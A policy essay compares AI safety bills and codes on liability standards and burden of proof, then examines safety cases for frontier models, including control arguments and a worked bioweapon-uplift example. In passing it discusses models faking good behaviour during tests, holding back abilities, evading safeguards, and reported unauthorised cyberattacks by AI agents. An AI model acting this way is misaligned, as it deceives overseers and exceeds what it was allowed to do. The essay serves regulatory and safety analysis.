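| Text | Status | Level required | Who must prove it | Who fills in the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk of critical harm | The state, in court | Developers, then judges |
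| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Risks acceptable under the developer's own criteria | The developer, to the Commission | The developer, subject to challenge |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer, to a verifier; the government, for a halt | Regulator, developer and verifier |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | The developer, if asked | Unsettled |
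| Hawley-Blumenthal | Bill | None; the developer must take part in testing | The developer, but only that it took part | Energy Department, then Congress |
| Sanders-Casar | Bill | Federal approval | The developer | A new federal department |

None of these texts sets a level of understanding that a developer must reach. Interpretability could serve only as evidence that a model meets some other standard.

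### Reasonable care

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Courts already apply the reasonable care standard to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

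Earlier versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance", which legislators softened to "reasonable care" in August 2024. To give reasonable assurance, a developer needs good grounds for believing that its model will not cause a catastrophe, whereas reasonable care is judged by the developer's conduct. A company could take every precaution known to the industry and still be unable to give that assurance, because nobody knew how to rule out a catastrophe.

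American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 decision by Judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a person is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, which is the reduction in the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Suppose $1 billion of extra monitoring would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The monitoring would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion, so a developer that refused to pay for it would be careless.

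Judges rarely have such figures, and they also look at what others in the same business do. Under SB 1047, they were to consider, among other things, whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. This comparison gives a court concrete evidence, but it also lets the leading companies influence the standard that will bind them. Hand dealt with this problem in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugboats responsible for sailing without working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because he thought an entire industry could be careless.

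Because the standard follows industry practice, it can become stricter without new legislation. If most leading developers began inspecting their models' internals for signs of deception before release, a court might well find that a company that skipped the inspection had not taken reasonable care. But a developer would learn this only from a judgment, perhaps years after the release.

Senators negotiating a bipartisan bill in September 2026 were considering a similar duty. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary would be able to request proof that developers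 were taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would qualify as reasonable. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the negotiators had not published the bill's text by 14 September.

The two descriptions may not impose the same duty. A company that designs a product with the goal of preventing catastrophe could satisfy a test of purpose even if it did the work badly, while "reasonable steps" would require it to do the work competently. The talks stalled later that month, so the difference has no practical effect for now, but it would decide cases if the senators revived the idea.

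### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would have independent verifiers judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The standard is therefore a comparison rather than a cap on risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office shows that the phrase was already a defined term in the June draft.

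Suppose, to illustrate how the test might work, that a model's benefits are worth $100 billion and that a catastrophe it might cause would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss equals the benefits when the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent ($100 billion divided by $1 trillion), so the model would pass at 9 per cent and fail at 11 per cent.

Few people would accept a 9 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but the result depends heavily on how the verifier values the model's benefits and the harm from a disaster. The $100 billion might be the value of everything people do with the model. If the developer's previous model could already do most of it, the new one might add only $5 billion. A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion if the verifier valued each life at $13 million, close to the figure US transport officials use.

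| Anticipated benefits | Size of catastrophe | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10% |
| $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | $13 trillion | about 0.8% |
| $5 billion | $13 trillion | about 0.04% |

A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe passes under the assumptions in the first row and fails under all the others. The definition does not specify whether to compare the model with its predecessor or with nothing, how to value a life, whether to count people abroad, or how far into the future to look. A verifier could defend more than one answer to each question, and the highest break-even chance in the table is 260 times the lowest.

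The comparison is also lopsided because the FRONTIER Act counts any kind of benefit but only catastrophic risks, which must arise from a single incident. If a model helped criminals defraud millions of people of small sums in separate incidents, the losses would not count against it, however large the total. The test is also very permissive for disasters not far above the bill's $1 billion minimum. A model with benefits of $100 billion would pass even if it were certain to cause one incident costing $2 billion.

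The test also differs from reasonable care, although both weigh costs against benefits. Suppose the model worth $100 billion in the earlier example has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. If a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance to 1 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by $40 billion, and Hand's formula would require the developer to adopt it. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The developer might still have to adopt the safeguard because it must explain in its safety framework how it incorporates widely accepted practices, but that requirement would not cover a new safeguard.

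If a statute requires only that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, a very useful model could meet the standard with worse safeguards than a less useful one. Drafters could prevent this by requiring developers first to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and then to show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. British workplace safety law has long contained the first requirement.

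There is good reason for a statute to weigh a model's benefits, because a model that helps attackers break into software may also help defenders repair it. A rule based only on the risk from attackers could keep a useful tool from hospitals and power companies. But a statute that weighs benefits needs to name who will decide what they are worth. Otherwise the developer, who knows the most about the model and gains the most from its release, will supply the first estimate and probably influence the final decision.

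### Criteria that developers choose

Under the EU Code, developers write their own acceptance criteria. For each major risk, a developer describes tiers defined by what a model can do, and explains which tiers would make the risk unacceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a developer can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

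The developer then applies its criteria with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. For example, if a developer considers a model unacceptable once it can complete 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, and believes its tests may understate that ability by 10 percentage points, it should treat a score of 50 per cent as the limit. Developers that sign the chapter agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

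That commitment is stronger than anything in California's SB 53, because the developer must stop if its own criteria require it. But two companies can reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. One might decide that the risk becomes unacceptable when a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen, and another only when a model helps an expert design a new one. A model that could do only the first would fail one company's criteria and pass the other's.

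The Code requires developers to justify their criteria, and the European Commission can reject a poor justification when it enforces the AI Act. Its response to the first weak justification will largely determine how strict this duty is. If the Commission accepts almost any reasoned explanation, developers will only have to meet the criteria they set themselves. It could instead begin to insist on particular limits, which would create a common European standard without amending the law.

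Representative Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a little too sweeping, because companies in several industries certify their own products. American carmakers, for instance, certify that their cars meet federal safety standards without waiting for approval, but the government writes those standards. AI developers could similarly do most of the testing themselves if somebody else decided what counted as a pass.

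### Laws that postpone the standard

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires testing but sets no pass mark, and it may not require developers to wait for the results. Section 4, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, allows deployment only if the developer participates in the testing programme. The bill does not define "participate" and requires the department only to "offer" standardised testing, so a company could argue that it was participating from the day it enrolled. If the drafters want officials to see the results before the public gets the model, they should make deployment depend on a completed report.

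This design makes sense as preparation for a later law, particularly because the tests would have to be at least as tough as the methods real attackers are likely to use to get round a model's safeguards. But until Congress acted again, the public would have no more protection than developers chose to provide. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Sanders-Casar bill also postpones the standard, but it keeps advanced models off the market in the meantime. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before release. The outline from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists "safe and secure" development as one of the aims, which leaves the department to decide almost everything about how safe a model must be.

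The bill has a firmer standard for certain abilities. It would ban systems with what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems as part of the definition of superintelligence itself. Under either description, a system with the listed abilities would be illegal regardless of its usefulness or safeguards.

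Such a prohibition avoids the valuation problems of the FRONTIER Act, but it depends on careful definitions. The Associated Press describes today's frontier models as writing their own internal code, and reports that they have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. If the ban applied to any capacity to deceive people or speed up AI research, it could cover models that millions of people already use. The sponsors presumably intend a higher threshold, but the final text would have to specify how much deception or acceleration would be prohibited.

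### Who fills in the detail

No statute can specify every test, and the tests it did specify would soon be out of date. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details to three parties. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers would choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability. Applicants for a verifier licence would propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how they would keep them up to date.

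Developers know their models best, verifiers would see several companies' work, and the Under Secretary answers to the public, but the arrangement does not make clear which of them should put a value on benefits and catastrophes. A developer could leave it to the verifier, the verifier could adopt the developer's estimates, and the Under Secretary could approve a verifier's plan that described its tests in detail but included little about how to weigh the results. If verifiers used different values, developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

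The Under Secretary could solve much of this by regulation, because the bill provides for minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments. These could include a standard value for a life, a list of the benefits that count, and a rule that verifiers compare each new model with its predecessor. The bill also gives verifiers a good reason to improve their methods, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier that relied only on questioning models could eventually have to learn to inspect their internals.

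The regulator's freedom to interpret the standard would depend partly on the courts. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide what an ambiguous statute means and need not accept an agency's interpretation just because it is reasonable. If Congress wants experts to decide what "outweigh" or "safe and secure" means for an AI model, it would be wise to give them that power expressly. Otherwise a developer that disliked the agency's interpretation could ask a judge to adopt a different one.

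### The burden of proof

Whether a product can be sold may depend on who bears the burden of proof. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. If the trials are inconclusive, the company cannot sell it. For dietary supplements, the law puts the burden on the government. A manufacturer can generally sell a supplement without approval, and to have it removed from the market, the FDA must show that it is unsafe.

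Ephedra, a herbal stimulant taken for weight loss, shows the drawback of the second approach. The FDA proposed restrictions in 1997 after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but it did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004. The supplements stayed on sale during those years because the evidence was uncertain, which would have kept a new drug off the market.

Both rules cause mistakes. Suppose 100 models are ready for release, of which 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous, and the available evidence is enough to prove which kind a model is for only half of each group. If developers must prove safety, 45 safe models reach the public, and the law blocks the other 45 along with all 10 dangerous ones. If the government must prove danger, all 90 safe models reach the public, but so do five dangerous ones. Moving the burden of proof to developers therefore blocks 45 more safe models to stop five more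 dangerous ones, which is worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good.

Putting the burden of proof on developers usually would not be worthwhile for ordinary software, but it very probably would be for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic. Who bears the burden also matters less as the evidence improves. If tests could settle nine cases in ten, putting the burden on developers would withhold only nine safe models, and putting it on the government would release only one dangerous one. Reliable interpretability methods would be valuable to both sides of this argument because fewer cases would depend on who bears the burden.

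The benefit-over-risk test is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a drug. A drug has a stated use, so regulators can weigh its benefits and risks for a particular group of patients, who bear most of the risk. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and a catastrophe could kill people who never used it. However, this greater danger to outsiders strengthens the case for making the developer prove its claims.

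SB 1047 would have put the burden of proof mainly on the state. Developers would have judged their own models first, and the attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, mostly after harm had occurred or become imminent. The senators' plan would put more of the burden on developers, who would have to keep their evidence ready but could go ahead unless the commerce secretary asked for proof. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Reuters. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

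The FRONTIER Act sets different standards for verification and suspension, and places the burden on different parties. A developer would have to convince its verifier that the model's benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. To suspend the model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and set out the factual basis in writing. A model could therefore fail the verifier's test because of a serious danger that was not imminent, and the emergency power to suspend it would not apply. The Act defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending", so a Secretary might argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if the harm is years away. A court might reject that argument because it would make the word "imminent" almost redundant.

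### Lost benefits, incumbents and foreign rivals

The main objection to making developers prove safety is that the public loses benefits whenever the law delays a safe model. Casar himself hopes that AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter American drug rules had more than halved the number of new drugs and harmed patients more than they helped them, although critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had other causes. Frontier models also have short commercial lives. If a model would produce $100 billion of benefits over a year before a better one replaced it, a three-month review might cost the public $25 billion.

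That figure assumes that people have nothing else to use in the meantime. If the new model would add only $5 billion over the year to what existing models provide, the same delay costs $1.25 billion. A developer can also prepare much of the evidence while its own staff test the model. Most delayed benefits still arrive eventually, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said last year that there was a one-in-four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press. He meant AI as a whole, not one model, but anybody who puts the risk at even a small fraction of that should accept some delay.

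Opponents also worry that a heavy burden protects large companies from competition. If preparing the evidence costs $50 million, that is 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion development budget and 10 per cent of a $500 million one. Established companies may also persuade the regulator to treat their own expensive practices as the standard. Legislators can reduce the burden on smaller developers by exempting them, as several of these texts do, and by paying for public tests that anyone can use. Industry influence over the standard is harder to avoid, because the leading companies have most of the expertise. That influence is a reason to have public officials decide what counts as a pass, and to be wary of a standard based entirely on existing industry practice.

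The most politically powerful objection concerns competition with China. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, as Roll Call reports. If only American developers stopped, Chinese companies, over which Congress has less influence, might release the same dangerous models a little later.

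Supporters of regulation answer that a law can apply to every model sold in the United States, whoever built it, so foreign companies would gain no advantage in the American market. They also point to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", and if he is right, American companies could undergo reviews lasting a few weeks without losing their lead. According to Reuters, even the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without harming America's position in the race.

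These answers are convincing for a standard of reasonable care, which need not delay a careful company, and fairly convincing for a review with a fixed deadline. They are weakest for a pause that lasts until a department that does not yet exist writes its rules, because nobody can say how much the pause would shrink the American lead. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A sponsor who wanted to keep approval before release could address part of his concern by writing an interim standard into the statute and giving the department a deadline for each decision.

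## The safety case as the form of evidence

Whatever standard a statute sets, a developer has to present its evidence in a form that others can judge. A regulator could issue a checklist of tests and precautions and pass every model that completes it, or it could ask for a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use. OpenAI hopes to produce safety cases for training runs. Several older industries already use them, with mixed results.

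### Why Britain gave up the checklist offshore

On 6 July 1988, fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Until then, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), inspectors had enforced a single set of rigid regulations on every installation. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator or owner of each installation prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for acceptance. Operators would have to identify the hazards on their own platforms and show how they would control them.

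Regulations followed in 1992. Hudson, an HSE official, explained in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that operating an installation without an approved case would be an offence after November 1995. Operators therefore had a full duty to demonstrate safety. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that they submitted 214 of 215 cases on time and the last a day late.

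A checklist works if the people who write it know in advance what can go wrong. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, the walls between sections could resist fire but not an explosion, so an inspector could have ticked off every wall and missed the danger. People writing a checklist for AI would know even less. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft to a specification. Standards for cars and aircraft software also prescribe how much safety work a given level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier AI has no such standard.

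But an argument is harder to judge than a checklist, and two competent reviewers may disagree about it. That is a problem for a law that attaches penalties to the result of the review.

### The parts of the argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a model that answers questions in an app therefore does not cover the same model when it runs a laboratory robot.

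A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of a cyberattack. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, explains why they together establish the top-level claim, and supports each one with evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential proposal for AI, proposes that developers begin by describing the whole system, including the monitoring software and the staff who review alerts. Developers would then list the outcomes they must prevent and justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. The case would hold for a fixed period, after which the developer would need a new assessment.

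It is easy for a safety case to leave out the explanation of how its evidence supports its claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering, criticise a published AI safety case template in which a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. A reader of such a case can see what the developer measured but not why the measurement is enough to establish the claim.

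A good case also lists its defeaters, the facts that would undermine it. For example, a company might offer a successful emergency drill as evidence that it could shut a model down quickly. Proof that its managers ignore the emergency procedure in practice would defeat that inference, even though the drill happened as described. Under Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues apply, an unresolved defeater leaves the affected claim and every claim above it unsupported.

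### The Nimrod review and Leveson's objections

An RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, says BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the safety case. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it missed the key dangers (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety". The ministry had outsourced the work, the people who operated the aircraft had too little say in it, and those who wrote the safety case assumed from the outset that the aircraft was safe.

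Nancy Leveson critically examined the whole approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her best-known objection is that people who have to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They will look for evidence that it is safe and tend to explain away the rest. The engineer Andrew Rae recounted a further worry of hers in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries.

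Leveson's critics have answered some of this. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that prescriptive rules alone would not have been enough offshore. Safety cases came from a careful inquiry into 167 deaths, not from a wish to make life easier for industry. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after development ends. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that a case free of it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

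On the mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not cripple civil aviation, where the regulator lets designated engineers approve much of the work. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 have somewhat weakened his objection. A congressional inquiry after the crashes criticised the delegation of certification work to Boeing's own employees.

The objection is therefore sound, but it applies to most ways in which a company can vouch for its own product, including completing a checklist. The practical remedy is to have someone else attack the argument. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They recommend challenges from within the team, then from colleagues outside it, and finally from other organisations. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence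 system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. A reviewer attributed the finding partly to the fact that the outsiders had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Clymer and colleagues propose formalising this by having independent experts write a "risk case" against the model, which the regulator would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. However, slides from the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator, show that the government refused Haddon-Cave's recommendation to rename safety cases "risk cases". Its refusal to change the name is little evidence about whether a second document arguing against the model would help.

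The engineers' stronger criticism is that developers assemble most AI safety cases after training, when they test the finished model and report that they found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues observe that nobody considers an aircraft engine safe merely because it did not fail in tests. Engineers also point to the decisions they made throughout its design to prevent failure. An AI developer could similarly record which hazardous material it removed from the training data and what its scoring rewarded. Much of that evidence will be missing if the developer waits until release to start writing the safety case.

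### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

Arguments that a model is safe differ mainly in their assumptions about what harm it could cause. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a given harm even if its users removed every restriction. A safeguards argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, is that the model might be able to cause the harm, but measures such as containment and monitoring would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm despite those measures, but reliably would not. Clymer and colleagues add a more distant possibility, in which people defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have already proved trustworthy.

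Inability is the easiest of these to support with evidence, but the first to fail as models become more capable. Developers choose harmless proxy tasks that a model would have to master before it could do something dangerous, and show that it fails them even after fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues rate such tests highly for strength and practicality but poorly for scalability, because a model able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases at AISI*, which the UK government's AI institute wrote before changing its name in February 2025, could still say that capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control. An inability argument about cyberattacks is hard to sustain for the strongest models now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

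Safeguards arguments last longer, but they also depend on the model's abilities being limited. A team of human attackers tries to defeat the safeguards, and the developer infers that the model could do no better. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that this inference becomes hard to justify once a model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. Developers would then have to rely on arguments that the model is trustworthy.

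The institute has published work on all three kinds. The list in UK AISI's *Safety Cases* starts with an inability template for cyberattacks in December 2024, followed by sketches of a control case in January 2025 and an alignment case in May, and an example about safeguards against misuse in June. Sketches are easier to produce than finished cases, and the alignment sketch addresses the hardest problem.

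Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Tests miss some situations, and the model might be faking, behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to do otherwise. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish a trustworthy model from one that is faking.

Interpretability evidence would be most valuable here, because it could show whether the model represented its own action as harmful or was pursuing an aim it had not disclosed. The same methods could strengthen the other arguments by checking whether a model has an ability despite scoring poorly on a test for it, or by giving a monitor something to watch besides the model's text. But Clymer and colleagues expected arguments against faking, and arguments based on what a model internally "knows", to require fundamental research advances. Lee and colleagues include mechanistic evidence in their list of seven families,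 but hold that large networks are not yet interpretable in causal terms. For now, a developer could offer interpretability evidence as one of several kinds of evidence.

The order in which these arguments fail matters to legislators. If a statute requires only capability tests, the only further requirement it can impose on a developer whose model crosses the danger threshold is to stop. If the statute accepts any kind of argument, developers will start arguing that their models are trustworthy before anyone can check that claim.

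### A case about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that, for the next six months, public access to its model through an app will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It defines a novice as someone without laboratory training, and material help as doubling the novice's chance of completing an essential step, compared with using only a search engine. It supports the claim with an inability argument, which has five sub-claims that must all be true.

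| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks tested cover the steps at which novices fail | Biosecurity experts' analysis of those steps | A route that avoids the tested steps |
| The model gives little help with harmless versions of those tasks | Scores with and without the model, including after fine-tuning | A much higher score with better prompting or tools |
| Results on those tasks predict success in a real laboratory | Trials in which novices carry out safe laboratory work | Novices who use the model do far better at the bench than the scores implied |
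| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Fine-tuning on experts' demonstrations; internal inspection | Signs that the model held back |
| The model will stay as the developer tested it | Security of the weights; controls on updates | Theft, further training or powerful new software |

The third sub-claim is the weakest. Studies in this area have generally examined whether AI helps people plan a hypothetical attack or write a laboratory protocol. Carrying out a complex protocol requires practical skill, which is one of the main barriers for novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports few public, systematic attempts to measure whether AI helps people do this.

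Examination scores could lead a reviewer to overestimate or underestimate how much a model would help with laboratory work. A model that answers every question correctly might be of little use to someone who cannot keep a cell culture free of contamination, while a model with modest scores might be very good at working out from a photograph what had gone wrong.

As models improve, the case depends more on this link. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues gave the example of a proxy task that requires scoring above 50 per cent on a set of questions about bioweapon development. If a model fails that task, its developer can argue that it lacks even the relevant knowledge. Once the model passes, the developer has to argue that lack of knowledge is not what holds novices back, and only laboratory trials can support that argument. A single well-run trial in which the model doubled novices' success would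 defeat the top claim, however good the rest of the evidence.

The developer could then rely on safeguards, arguing that they would prevent a novice from getting help that the model is able to give. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument. A red team attacks the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer uses that estimate to model how far the extra effort would deter misuse, and continues to update the result after release. The top claim can keep the same wording, but its defeaters change. A new way to evade the safeguards, which would have been irrelevant to the inability argument, now threatens the whole case.

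### How doubt accumulates

If the five sub-claims in the table are independent and all necessary, a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each should be only about 77 per cent sure of the top claim (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). To be 95 per cent sure of the top claim, the reviewer would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each sub-claim.

Barrett and colleagues did this for a fragment of a published safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. They assigned illustrative confidence values of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to the evidence for those three steps, and further values to the reasoning that connects them, which gave an overall confidence of 20 per cent. An overall confidence of 95 per cent would require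 about 99.3 per cent in each of the seven components, and the fragment is only a small part of the full argument.

The alternative is to add up the doubts. If each of five sub-claims carries 5 per cent doubt, the doubt about the conclusion is at most 25 per cent, so confidence is at least 75 per cent. This minimum holds whether or not the sub-claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe the method as assuming independence.

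Sub-claims are usually related, because the same team, budget and assumptions lie behind several of them. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the developer has misunderstood the threat so badly that all five sub-claims are false, and that small separate doubts bring confidence in each one down to 95 per cent. Confidence in the top claim is then about 91 per cent, compared with 77 per cent if the sub-claims were independent. If the sub-claims could only be true or false together, it would be 95 per cent.

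Shared faults make backups less reliable, the opposite of their effect on a chain of necessary claims. Suppose either of two safeguards would be enough, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail 0.25 per cent of the time. If there is a 4 per cent chance that a shared misunderstanding defeats both, they fail together about 4 per cent of the time, 16 times as often. A reviewer who assumes independence will therefore be too pessimistic about the chain and much too optimistic about the backups. Excessive optimism is the dangerous mistake, and it is most likely in safeguards arguments.

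Confidence in an argument is also different from the risk that the argument describes. If a developer argues that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, and a reviewer is 77 per cent confident in the argument, the remaining 23 per cent is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the argument is wrong, not the chance of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent in that case, the overall chance is about 2.4 per cent (0.77 × 0.1 per cent plus 0.23 × 10 per cent), and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

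Producing such figures need not take long. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found that six published cases had an average of 370 elements, and estimated that quantifying confidence in a case of about that size would take 13 to 26 hours. They assumed rather than measured the time needed for each judgement, but even ten times as many hours would cost very little compared with a frontier training run.

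It is doubtful whether numerical estimates of confidence in a safety case mean anything. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. The techniques' inventors typically gave an example with a plausible answer but did not test the technique through experiments or past cases.

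Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more consistent by using language models as a panel of experts. The panel rated seven of eight possible defeaters of the cyberattack case as more likely than not to hold, with probabilities of 62 to 73 per cent. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but models trained on similar text could repeat the same error every time. The numbers are most useful for finding the weakest part of an argument and are not yet good enough for a statute to use as a pass mark.

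### What a statute would have to prescribe

If a law required a safety case without specifying its contents, developers would decide for themselves what to include. The explanation of safeguards that SB 53 requires already amounts to a rudimentary safety case. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that full cases could help developers carry out the plans in their safety frameworks, so a legislature could build on documents that companies already write.

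The statute would first need a template. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidelines into hard standards wherever they can, because these are more objective. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is useful because it can adapt to each system, and that fixed rules would defeat this purpose. The law can give both groups most of what they want by fixing the headings and leaving the reasoning to the developer. Every case would have to state its scope, period, assumptions, sub-claims and known defeaters, and the regulator could add compulsory tests for particular dangers as methods mature. The law should also require an outline before training begins, as the offshore rules did for new installations at the design stage, so that developers record their early decisions as they make them.

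The law would have to name the reviewers and give them access to the underlying evidence, since a summary can hide a weak step in the argument. It should also have regulators fund red teams, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, so that experts put at least as much effort into finding faults in the safety case as into defending it.

The standard of review could change the result as much as the evidence does. A reviewer might ask whether a reasonable developer could believe the argument, or whether the reviewer believes it. The bioweapon case might pass the first standard without any laboratory trials, because reasonable people disagree about whether written tests are a good predictor of practical success, but it would probably fail the second. Legislators could make either standard stricter by requiring the developer to refute every defeater or record it as a remaining risk that somebody has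 formally accepted. In British practice, the duty holder, usually the company, decides whether to accept such a risk. That is harder to defend when most of the possible victims are outside the company, and a statute could reserve the decision for a public official.

Finally, the law would need triggers for updating the case. HSE has guidance on material changes to offshore safety cases. For AI, the triggers would include the substantial modifications that would require a new report under the FRONTIER Act, and the discovery of a better way to bring out a model's abilities. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may change a model without telling the companies that build products on it, so suppliers would need a duty to notify these customers. Some evidence changes continuously, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to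 revise confidence while a system is running.

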